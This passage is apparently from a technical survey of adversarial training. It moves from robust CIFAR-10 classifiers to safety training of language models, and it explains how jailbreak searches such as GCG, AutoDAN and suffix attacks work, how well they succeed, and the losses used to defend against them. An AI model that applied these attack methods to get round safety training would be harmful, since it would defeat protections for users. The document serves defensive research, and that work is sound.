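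Data seems to account for most of the gain since 2019. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has several leaderboard entries that help separate the effect of data from that of network size. Its WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.20% without extra pictures and 65.88% with them. This network was only 0.3 points better than a WideResNet-34-20 when neither had extra pictures, but 3.1 points better than a WideResNet-28-10 when both did. A bigger network therefore seems to help much more when it has enough pictures to learn from.

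Synthetic pictures later replaced real ones. They come from image generators that imitate CIFAR-10, so the supply has no fixed limit, and better generators produce more useful pictures. However, training the 2024 network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which is a lot of computing for a task with ten labels and pictures 32 pixels wide.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained that network after working out how far more scale could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the resulting losses. For perfect synthetic pictures, one of these is

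L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become.

The formulas also showed that earlier record-holders had trained networks that were too large on too little data. With the same computing budget as the 2023 record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and reached 71.59%, about a percentage point above that record.

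But the fitted E implies a limit of about 90% robust accuracy. Getting close to that limit would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. On this estimate, matching human performance through scale alone is infeasible even on CIFAR-10.

To investigate the predicted accuracy ceiling, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. The attack had blurred some objects beyond recognition and made other pictures look convincingly like the wrong animal. Assuming people would label every other attacked picture correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original label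 no longer fitted. Excluding these raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The agreement between the two 90% figures is suggestive but weak evidence. One is an extrapolation across about nine orders of magnitude of computing, and the other is based on three people, all of them authors, labelling pictures made to fool one network. The 96.46% is also partly circular, because a picture counted as valid only if people could label it correctly. The invalid pictures are stronger evidence. They mean that ε = 8/255, a limit chosen to keep the label unchanged, sometimes fails to do so, and that a perfect score would be the wrong target.

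Later work has not clearly revised the ceiling. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers attack success by about 13 points, but it tested models on random perturbations, masks and altered versions of the ImageNet photograph collection. Models withstand these much more easily than a search for the worst case.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the remaining gap. For each label, they take the set of all possible pictures to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence, and estimate its dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the pictures vary. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. For an ordinary network, the set for each label had a dimension of about 3,060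 by one measure, compared with about 10 for natural photographs with that label. A set that varies in nearly every direction passes close to almost every point, so almost any picture is close to one that the network confidently labels "cat". In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random picture to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises from very low to full.

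Across 18 networks, the dimension of the sets fell as robust accuracy rose, but even the most robust network had sets of about 250 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues also started with random noise and altered it until a network became confident of a label. This mostly produced more noise, but with a network of 71% robust accuracy they got a recognisable horse, dog and deer, all from sets of relatively low dimension.

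The correlation may overstate the link between robustness and dimension. Robust networks assign ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures a confidence of only 60% to 70%, so a 90% threshold selects a more extreme set for them than for ordinary networks, and this alone could lower the measured dimension. The result still illustrates how differently a network with a record-level score and a person divide the space of pictures into classes.

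### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a case in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. One strong feature of the input matches the label 95% of the time. Many weak features average +η in one class and −η in the other. Together the weak features predict the label almost perfectly, but an attacker who can move each of them by 2η can make them look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature is too large for the attacker to reverse.

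Suppose a classifier gets 99% of unaltered inputs right. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases and the classifier in at most 1%, so when the strong and weak features disagree, the classifier must follow the weak ones at least four times out of five. Now the attacker flips the weak features. In the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, the input looks just like one of those disagreements, so the classifier follows the weak features, and is wrong, at least four times out of five. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

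The argument is sound for this data, but it doesn't prove that the same is true of photographs, and people are both accurate and robust to changes this small.

In 2019, Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a loss that makes the trade-off adjustable. Their method, TRADES, solves

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards accuracy on the unaltered picture. The second penalises the largest change in the network's answer that an attacker can cause, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger β makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures.

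If a network choosing between two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered picture and 0.6 on the worst altered version, the first term is −log 0.9, or 0.11, and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the second term contributes 1.13. Most of the loss therefore penalizes the change in probabilities between the two pictures, even though the network chooses the right label for both. In the table above, TRADES scored about two points lower on unaltered pictures than the 2017 network of the same design and nine points higher under attack.

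Adversarial training now reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than it did for Mądry and colleagues, who lost about eight points. On RobustBench, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly. A robust one trained with 20 million synthetic pictures labels 92.44% correctly, and 67.31% under AutoAttack. This comparison somewhat understates the loss, because the ordinary network had no synthetic pictures to learn from. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design and still found a substantial loss of accuracy.

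Without extra data, progress on small networks is slow. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists a method from 2020 with 81.11% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 50.09% under AutoAttack, and another from 2023 with 81.90% and 49.40%. The two methods have nearly the same average score, so the newer one has mostly traded accuracy under attack for accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### Why robustness needs more data

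In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had given a reason to expect large gains from more data. They studied two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in d dimensions. With the right amount of scatter, a single labelled example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, but learning a robust one requires a number of examples that grows roughly as √d.

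The penalty ε‖w‖₁ for linear classifiers shows why. Let each coordinate of a centre be +1 or −1, let the noise in each coordinate be about d^¼, and use one example as the weights w. On a clean input, the noise in different coordinates largely cancels, while the signal adds up to a margin of about d. An attacker can shift every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, so the effects add up to about ε · d · d^¼, which exceeds d in high dimensions. Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n, so the damage falls below the margin once n reaches about ε²√d.

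More recent experiments suggest that the benefit of more data tapers off. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) trained provably robust networks and found that each doubling of the data helped less than the one before.

Scarce data also leads to robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy on new pictures late in training that Robey and colleagues later tried to prevent with a different loss for the attacker. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented it in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). They argued that stopping PGD training early matched nearly all the gains that newer algorithms had claimed. On the leaderboard, their network has 53.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 53.08% for TRADES, which is consistent with their argument, though their network was wider. Bartoldson and colleagues got round the problem another way in their scaling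 experiments, by generating so many synthetic pictures that the network saw almost every one only once and had little chance to memorise it.

### Sudden collapse in one-step training

One-step training takes little compute, but the networks it produced in 2017 had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter revived it in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020) by starting the step from a random point in the perturbation set. Their small network reaches 43.21% robust accuracy on RobustBench, less than a point below the much larger network of 2017.

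Adversarial training with a one-step attack has a characteristic failure called catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. The network has learned a loss surface that curves within the perturbation set, so that a single large step ends at an input it still classifies correctly. Training computes the loss only at the end of that step, so the training loss doesn't reveal the failure.

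The danger grows with ε. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports CIFAR-100 results for a one-step method that adds stronger random noise. At ε = 8/255, the method's accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.68%, close to the 23.78% of ten-step PGD training. At 32/255, its accuracy was 0%, compared with 4.13% for PGD training.

Researchers still haven't fully solved catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a strong, fast training method collapsed in half its runs on CIFAR-10. With an added safeguard, it collapsed in none of four runs and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is limited evidence, because a method that collapses half the time would still get through four runs in a row about once in 16 attempts.

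### Changes outside the training set

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change in the perturbation set. Another common limit on attackers is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Under a limit of 0.5, which is standard for CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes only one pixel value can move it by half the brightness scale, about 16 times what ε = 8/255 allows.

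Training against one limit can even make a model worse under the other. For example, suppose two linear classifiers each have a clean margin of 1. The first puts a weight of 1 on a single input of size 1. The second puts a weight of 0.02 on each of 100 inputs of size 0.5. An attacker who can change every input by 0.3 lowers the first margin to 0.7 and the second to 0.4, so adversarial training with that limit favours the first. An attacker who can make a change with a total Euclidean length of 1.2 lowers each margin by 1.2 times the Euclidean length of the weights. The first margin falls to −0.2, which is an error, but the second falls only to 0.76.

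Athalye and colleagues note that training a deep network only against per-pixel changes gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues treat robustness to small bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for security, and say that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

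Robust accuracy falls quickly when a developer enlarges the perturbation set. In the 2025 comparison of one-step and multi-step training, ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 gave 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is close to the 10% a classifier would score by always giving the same label.

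## How is the min-max problem rewritten for a text generator?

Because a text generator has no label to preserve and its attacker has no original text to stay close to, researchers have adapted the formula of Mądry and colleagues by replacing the label, the perturbation set and the loss. They still alternate between searching for attacks and updating the model. The usual form of the result is not a min-max problem, although it resembles one.

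### From keeping a label to avoiding harm

The aim itself has changed, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out. A robust classifier needs label invariance. If f(x) is the label it gives to a picture x, and y is the correct label, then

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S

A safe generator needs output safety. Let h(z) be 1 if a response z is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then

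h(z) = 0 for every response z to every prompt x

This condition doesn't refer to an original prompt or a neighbourhood around one, and the attacker's changes don't have to preserve meaning. Bartoldson and colleagues had to discount attacked pictures that no longer matched their labels, but a jailbreak that is rambling or changes the subject still counts if the response is harmful. Hu and colleagues therefore treat prompts as triggers for bad responses.

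A model that refuses every request has perfect output safety, so a developer who trains for output safety has to include competence as a separate goal. Label invariance already requires ordinary competence, because pictures have different labels and a classifier that always gave the same answer would get most pictures wrong.

No one can train on every prompt, so Hu and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing among them. Let q be the distribution of prompts and responses in natural language. They train on the part of it where the response is harmful:

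q̃(x, z) = q(x, z | h(z) = 1)

To sample from q̃, one picks a harmful response and then a prompt that tends to go with it. If 70% of the prompts that lead to a certain harmful text are plain requests and 30% are questions about history, training would include both kinds in that proportion. Hu and colleagues argue that a limited training budget should go to prompts that are likely to draw out harm. But attackers don't pick prompts at random from natural language, and automated searches often produce strings that nobody would write and that have almost no probability under q̃. Hu and colleagues therefore still run an adversarial search around each sampled prompt.

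### A pair of answers in place of a label

Like the classification error, h jumps between 0 and 1, so it provides no useful gradient. Training instead uses two written responses to each harmful prompt x: a safe answer y that the model should give and a harmful target ŷ that the attacker wants. The probability that the model responds to x with exactly y, written p(y | x), does have a useful gradient.

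The safe answer can be simple. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used the same one-sentence refusal for every harmful prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used one language model to write refusals and another, trained to be helpful, to write the harmful targets. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) calls for the model to offer safe information on a related subject rather than only refuse.

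With the model held fixed, the search looks for the altered prompt that makes the harmful target most likely:

x* = argmax over x′ ∈ T(x) of log p(ŷ | x′)

T(x) contains every altered version of x that the threat model allows. The search over this set is called targeted because the attacker wants one particular output, whereas Mądry and colleagues' attacker accepts any wrong label.

### What the attacker may change

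Researchers have used three main kinds of set for T(x). Let x be a prompt of n tokens, v₁ to vₙ, from a vocabulary V.

In a suffix attack, the attacker leaves the request alone and adds m tokens of any kind after it:

T(x) = { x ⊕ s : s ∈ Vᵐ }

where ⊕ joins two pieces of text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and m = 20, this set has about 10⁹⁰ members. Tokens are separate items with nothing in between, so an attacker can't move a little way along a gradient as with pixels.

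A second set contains rephrasings:

T(x) = R(x) = { x′ : x′ makes the same request as x in other words }

Rephrasing is closer to what people do when they write jailbreaks, but whether a text belongs to R(x), the set of rephrasings of x, depends on its meaning. No formula can test for this, and no projection step can move a text from outside the set back into it. In practice, a program or another language model generates a sample of rephrasings, and the search covers only those.

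The third set makes text behave more like pictures. Before a language model does anything else, it converts each token v into a list of numbers, its embedding e(v). The attacker may shift each embedding by a limited distance:

T(x) = { (e(v₁) + δ₁, …, e(vₙ) + δₙ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i }

Each token's vector can move anywhere within a ball of radius ε around its original position. PGD works almost as before. Xhonneux and colleagues move δ in the direction that raises log p(ŷ | x + δ), then shorten any δᵢ longer than ε to length ε. They measure ε relative to the average size of the model's embeddings and set it to 0.05 for Mistral-7B, so each token's vector can move by up to about 5% of that size.

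A user can type any member of the suffix or rephrasing sets, but most points in the ball correspond to no text, as *MIXAT* (2025) notes, so nobody could type them. Developers use the ball because searching it takes little compute, and they hope that a model that resists these shifts will also resist real prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues use the same construction deeper in the network, shifting the hidden activations computed from the prompt.

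The sets can be combined. *MIXAT* centres the ball on rephrasings as well as on the original request:

T(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

This covers more than the union of R(x) and a ball around x, because the union contains no shifted rephrasings.

For images, ε determines what a robustness result means. Its role is looser for text, since no radius in embedding space corresponds to "the same request". Hu and colleagues remove the limit by setting ε to infinity, so only the number and size of the steps limit the attack. This leaves one fewer number to tune, which may be convenient in training, but T(x) no longer describes any particular attacker, and "the worst case in T(x)" means little when an unlimited shift can replace the prompt with anything.

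### Toward, away and utility

Once the search has returned x*, the developer updates the model to lower a loss with three parts. Xhonneux and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues. In full, the update solves

min over θ of E[ −log p(y | x*) + log p(ŷ | x*) ] + E[ −log p(b | a) ]

The first average is over harmful prompts with their pairs of answers, and the second is over ordinary requests a with good answers b.

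The toward loss, −log p(y | x*), falls as the safe answer becomes more likely under attack. The away loss, log p(ŷ | x*), falls as the harmful target becomes less likely. Minimizing the away loss directly opposes the search, which has just raised the same quantity.

The away loss would not be enough by itself, because a generator can express the same harmful content in many ways, and probability taken from ŷ can move to a slightly reworded version of it. *MIXAT* gives this as the reason for combining the two losses. The toward loss addresses the problem because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. If y has a probability of 0.95, all other responses together, including harmful ones, have at most 0.05.

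The utility loss, −log p(b | a), is the standard training loss on ordinary conversations. Without it, a model could minimise the toward loss by giving the refusal y to every prompt. Mazeika and colleagues found that they needed the utility loss to prevent this.

Xhonneux and colleagues call their version C-AdvUL (continuous adversarial unlikelihood), or CAT in the final paper. It combines the three-part loss with the embedding ball. They weighted the toward and away losses at 0.5 each and the utility loss at 1, and used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

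Another way to preserve usefulness, described by Sheshadri and colleagues, is to penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used in TRADES, between the original and trained models' answers to ordinary requests. Training with cross-entropy makes the model imitate the answers in the utility data, which may be worse than its own, whereas the divergence penalty only discourages change. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the penalty may be better when the data is poor compared with the model. Hu and colleagues also adopted it.

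### A loss without a floor

The toward loss can't fall below 0, its value when the safe answer has a probability of 1. The away loss has no lower limit, because log p(ŷ | x*) goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches 0. Reducing p(ŷ) from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the away loss by 6.9, as much as raising p(y) from one in a thousand to certainty lowers the toward loss. The first change has almost no effect on the model's behavior, while the second takes the model from hardly ever refusing to always refusing.

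In preliminary experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the away loss tended to dominate training and that the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. They noticed similar trouble with the toward loss. They therefore introduced cut-offs, −5 for the away loss and 0.5 for the toward loss, beyond which further improvement counts for almost nothing. These values correspond to a probability of about 0.7% for the harmful target and 61% for the safe answer. Below a cut-off c, a loss ℓ becomes

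0.999c + 0.001ℓ

so its gradient shrinks to a thousandth. For example, an away loss of −10 becomes −5.005. (The formula printed in the paper flattens the loss above the cut-off instead, which would have the opposite effect. The paper's appendix describes the version given here.) Strictly speaking, the away loss still has no floor, but the reward for pushing it down is now tiny.

Because the loss has no lower bound, a low average worst-case loss also no longer guarantees that few inputs are open to attack. That guarantee held for the classifier because cross-entropy is never negative. For example, a generator might have a loss of −10 on 99 harmful prompts and 4.5 on another, where p(ŷ) is 0.9 and p(y) is 0.01. Its average loss is about −9.9. Another model might have a loss of −3 on all 100 prompts, with p(y) at 0.95 and p(ŷ) just under 0.05. The first model has a much better average, although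 it produces the harmful target nine times out of ten on one prompt.

An alternative is to replace log p(ŷ) with −log(1 − p(ŷ)), which can't fall below 0. Its slope with respect to log p(ŷ) is p(ŷ)/(1 − p(ŷ)), which shrinks as the harmful target becomes less likely, from 0.43 when p(ŷ) is 0.3 to 0.01 when p(ŷ) is 0.01. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this version and could not find a setting that made a model robust and left it useful. However, Sheshadri and colleagues use it in their training loss and report robust models that lose little ordinary ability. Sheshadri and colleagues' attacks act on hidden layers as well as embeddings, so the two results are not directly comparable.

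Hu and colleagues instead kept the unbounded away loss and removed the cut-offs, which they found improved robustness. However, a theorem in the same paper gives no useful guarantee for an unbounded loss. The theorem limits the error from training on computer-generated prompts instead of natural ones to 2Mη, where η measures how far the generated prompts are from natural ones and M is the largest size the loss can have. If the loss has no floor, M is infinite, so the theorem provides no finite limit. They note that a developer can enforce a finite M by clipping the loss, but the loss they describe training with is unbounded.

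### A reference model in place of utility data

C-AdvIPO, a second method from Xhonneux and colleagues (later renamed CAPO), has no separate utility loss. It adapts direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a common way of training chat models on pairs of responses where one is preferred to the other. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before this training, the reference model. Let p₀ be the reference model's probabilities, and define

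r = log[ p(y | x*) / p(ŷ | x*) ] − log[ p₀(y | x) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

The first logarithm measures how strongly the trained model favours the safe answer under attack, and the second does the same for the original model without an attack. C-AdvIPO minimises the average of

(r − 1/(2β))²

where β is a number that the developer chooses. This squared form comes from a variant of DPO called identity preference optimisation, or IPO, and Xhonneux and colleagues chose it because it is less prone to overfitting. (Their printed formula has a minus sign in front, which suits DPO's loss but would make the update go the wrong way here.)

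C-AdvIPO uses β = 0.25 for the model Gemma, which makes the target for r equal to 2. Suppose the original model, without an attack, gives the safe answer a probability of 0.4 and the harmful target 0.1, a ratio of 4. The trained model should then reach a ratio of 4 × e², or about 30, under attack. If an attack brings the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, r is −1.79 and the loss is 14.4. If they are 0.89 and 0.03 under attack, the loss is practically zero. If training continued until the ratio reached 1,000, the loss would climb back to 12.4, so C-AdvIPO has a natural stopping point and needs no cut-offs.

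Xhonneux and colleagues say that the loss implicitly keeps the trained model close to the original, which stops it from collapsing into refusing everything. This is plausible, since reaching a fixed target is less likely to require drastic changes to the model. But the loss is computed only on harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure how the model responds to ordinary requests. It also constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the safe answer and the harmful target. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.0001 satisfy it as well as 0.89 and 0.03 do, though with the first pair nearly all responses are something else. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the reference model can replace utility data.

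The reference model receives the original prompt x, not the attacked x*. Xhonneux and colleagues report that attacking the prompts of both models made DPO training unstable. They suspect that the reference model's answers to unattacked prompts are roughly the right target for the trained model. Under attack, the reference model may hardly ever refuse, which would make its answers a poor target.

### The search and the update pull apart

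In Mądry and colleagues' formula, the attacker raises exactly the number that the developer lowers. The recipe for generators doesn't have this property. The search raises log p(ŷ), while the update lowers log p(ŷ) − log p(y), leaving the utility loss aside. Consider two invented changes to the same prompt:

| Change | p(y) | p(ŷ) | Toward plus away loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
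| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.69 |

The search returns A because 0.3 is greater than 0.2. But the training loss is the logarithm of p(ŷ)/p(y), and this ratio is 1.5 for A and 2 for B. B is therefore the worst case for the training loss, yet the update never uses it.

Danskin's theorem justifies an update only at the input with the highest training loss. A is not that input, so the argument doesn't apply as it stands, even if the search is perfect. An update at A lowers the loss there from 0.41, but it may leave the loss at B unchanged at 0.69 or raise it.

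The mismatch comes entirely from the toward loss. The away loss is a proper min-max problem, since the search maximises log p(ŷ) and the update reduces the same quantity. Xhonneux and colleagues mention running a separate search for each loss as a possible repair, but leave it to future work. The search for the toward loss would make the safe answer as unlikely as possible and return B, with a loss of 2.30. The search for the away loss would return A, with a loss of −1.20. The sum is 1.10, which is above the true worst case of 0.69. Training on this sum would lower an upper limit on the worst case, and Danskin's theorem could apply to each loss separately, but every prompt would need a second search.

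Earlier work on hidden-layer attacks, which Sheshadri and colleagues call untargeted, avoids the mismatch by leaving ŷ out. The attacker maximises the training loss on the desired answer and the developer minimises it, as for a classifier. But the attacker can then succeed by turning a refusal into harmless gibberish. The developer would spend training effort on such failures without using what they already know about which outputs to prevent.

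Sheshadri and colleagues give their own attacker a fuller objective than log p(ŷ). Their search also makes the safe answer less likely, by minimising

−log p(ŷ) − log(1 − p(y))

which is their training loss with the two answers swapped. This narrows the gap without closing it. The attack's loss is 1.43 for A and 1.71 for B, so the search still returns A. The training loss is 1.97 for A and 2.53 for B, so B is still worse for the developer. Each side's objective counts both answers, but the logarithms weigh them differently.

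The mismatch may not be a mistake. Robey and colleagues wanted separate objectives for the two sides even in classification, and a jailbreaker likewise wants harmful output and doesn't care about the developer's loss. Change A yields the harmful target more often than B, so it is the better attack. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* gives the attacker and defender separate rewards from the start, and the game is zero-sum only if one reward is the negative of the other.

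But two guarantees that Robey and colleagues had for classifiers fail here. The first is that a perfect search with their attacker's objective finds an error whenever one exists. A perfect search for a prompt that produces ŷ can still miss one that produces some other harmful text. The second is that their defender's loss is an upper bound on the error. The toward loss alone is an upper bound on the chance of a harmful response, since −log p(y) is always at least 1 − p(y), but the bound no longer holds once the away loss is added. For example, if p(y) is 0.2, p(ŷ) is 0.01 and other harmful responses have a combined probability of 0.5, the two losses add up to −3.0, although the model produces harmful text about half the time.

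## What happens when the search runs over actual text?

### People as the search

The simplest way to search over text is to ask people to do it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues paid contractors to attack a filter on a story generator. The generator took three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The filter, a classifier with 304 million parameters, scored how likely the new sentence was to describe a character being injured. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold and drew another. A failure was a sentence that described an injury but passed the filter. The researchers chose injuries because contractors could recognise them easily, and used them as a stand-in for settings where one failure could be catastrophic.

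They attacked the filter in three rounds and retrained it after each one. In the first, contractors wrote passages by hand and submitted those that the filter scored below 5% even though the contractors believed someone got hurt. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. In the third, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score, as estimated from the gradient. Clicking a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

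As with images, each example had a correct label. But the attackers could write anything, and a rewrite could change the label, so other contractors had to check the results. They found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten training examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites.

Adversarial training made attacks slower. Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original filter and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, the average rose from 13 to 26 minutes. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In samples of ten per filter, the worst failure from the original revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final filter only implied that a character's father had died. But only one researcher rated the samples, and team members using the tool could still get direct injuries past the final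 filter.

On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no visible difference. Among 100,033 new passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the filter missed two or three of them, including the version with no adversarial training. The filters missed so few because the threshold was very strict, a score of about 0.2%, which also made them reject about a quarter of the harmless passages. Raters liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. With two misses in 2,447, the true failure rate could be as high as about three in a thousand, so the test was too small to detect an improvement.

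Doubling the attacker's time is a modest gain for a project that aimed to avoid even a single catastrophic failure. Human search is also slow, since finding a thousand failures at 13 minutes each takes more than 200 hours. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to carry out the attacks but did not succeed.

### Why tokens are hard to search

Each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes by the size of the vocabulary, so a program can't try them all, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps would help. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the prompt. Replacing the token v there with v′ changes the loss by approximately

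(e(v′) − e(v)) · g

This estimate is reliable only for small moves, but swapping one token for another makes the embedding jump. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the loss is (e − 1)², and the current token sits at 0, where the gradient is −2. For a token at 0.5, the estimated change in loss is −1 and the true change is −0.75. For a token at 3, the estimated change is −6, but the loss rises by 3. Ranking the two swaps by the gradient estimate therefore puts the one that raises the loss first.

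Early searches over text were weak enough to make models look safe. In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported that the training behind the chat model Vicuna held up against the best existing text attacks. The next month, Zou and colleagues published a better search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reported that GCG raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a version of Vicuna from 5% to 79%.

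With the model held fixed, GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap of one suffix token would lower −log p(ŷ | x ⊕ s), the attacker's loss for the request x with the suffix s. It draws a random sample from the most promising swaps, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss. Then it repeats the process from the new suffix. The search is greedy because it always takes the best swap it has found, and it changes one coordinate, or token position, at a time. It can therefore miss an improvement that requires changing two tokens together.

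Most of the computation goes into testing the token changes that the gradient suggests. The attack that Jain and colleagues tested ran for 500 steps against two models and used 513,000 model evaluations, or about 513 per model at each step. They estimated that it took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

GCG also performs poorly with a second objective. Its suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a filter that rejects improbable text caught nearly all of them. Jain and colleagues then added fluency to the attacker's loss. At the heaviest fluency weighting at which the attack still had any effect, only 20% of suffixes got past a version of the filter that checks short stretches of text. An attack on images would normally satisfy two such objectives easily. The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, so it was too crude to use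 alone.

### A negative result without a search

Jain and colleagues judged that training against GCG would take too much computation, so they tried training without the search. They mixed attack prompts that people had written for an earlier project into the ordinary instructions used to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. About one training prompt in five was harmful. In one version, the model learned to refuse these prompts. In another, training also made the model less likely to give the harmful answer that came with each prompt.

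The second version made the model respond to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When Jain and colleagues reduced the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then 5%, the model repeated a single token. Xhonneux and colleagues later had a similar problem with an unbounded away loss.

The first version stayed usable but gained almost no robustness. In its best run, GCG succeeded on 95% of harmful requests, compared with 96% for the same model before the extra training.

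This result is weak evidence against adversarial training. Even without an attack, the model complied with 95% of harmful requests before the extra training and 89% afterwards. It had hardly learned to refuse, so an attack had little to overcome. The prompts were also fixed in advance, with no search for the model's current weaknesses, so the method lacked its inner maximisation. Jain and colleagues were clear that they had only approximated adversarial training, and they left open whether a search that needs less compute could make the full version work.

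### R2D2: a pool of unfinished attacks

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard collection of 510 harmful behaviours for testing models. It also brought the search back into training, with a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. A single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, a leading chip of the time. Training for 500 updates with eight new attacks per update would have required 4,000 attacks, or more than 1,300 hours of chip time.

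R2D2 saves most of this by carrying unfinished attacks over from one update to the next, an idea that Mazeika and colleagues took from fast adversarial training of image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Fill a pool with 180 cases, each consisting of an attack prompt and the harmful target it should produce.
2. Draw eight cases at random.
3. Run five GCG steps on each of them against the current model, and keep the improved prompts in the pool.
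4. Update the model on the eight improved prompts, together with ordinary conversations.
5. Return to step 2. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

The update uses the toward, away and utility losses, with the bounded form −log(1 − p(ŷ)) for the away loss.

Over 500 updates, the method draws each case about 22 times and runs five search steps on it each time. Even a case that is never reset therefore gets only about 110 search steps, compared with 500 in the attack that Jain and colleagues ran. A case goes about 22 updates on average between draws, while the model's parameters keep changing, but the five new steps adapt it to the current parameters before the model trains on it again.

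Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the estimate for fresh attacks. This was still a lot of computation. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model for five GCG steps, so the eight attacks in one update take more than 20,000 forward passes.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the R2D2 model and two others of about the same size. Zephyr 7B has the same base model as R2D2 and shares much of its training code, but Zephyr's developers did not train it to avoid harmful output. Llama 2 7B Chat went through several rounds of training against attacks written by people.

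| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 62.5 | 4.9 | 21.2 |
| AutoPrompt, a similar token search | 60.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves such templates | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| PAP, persuasive rewording | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
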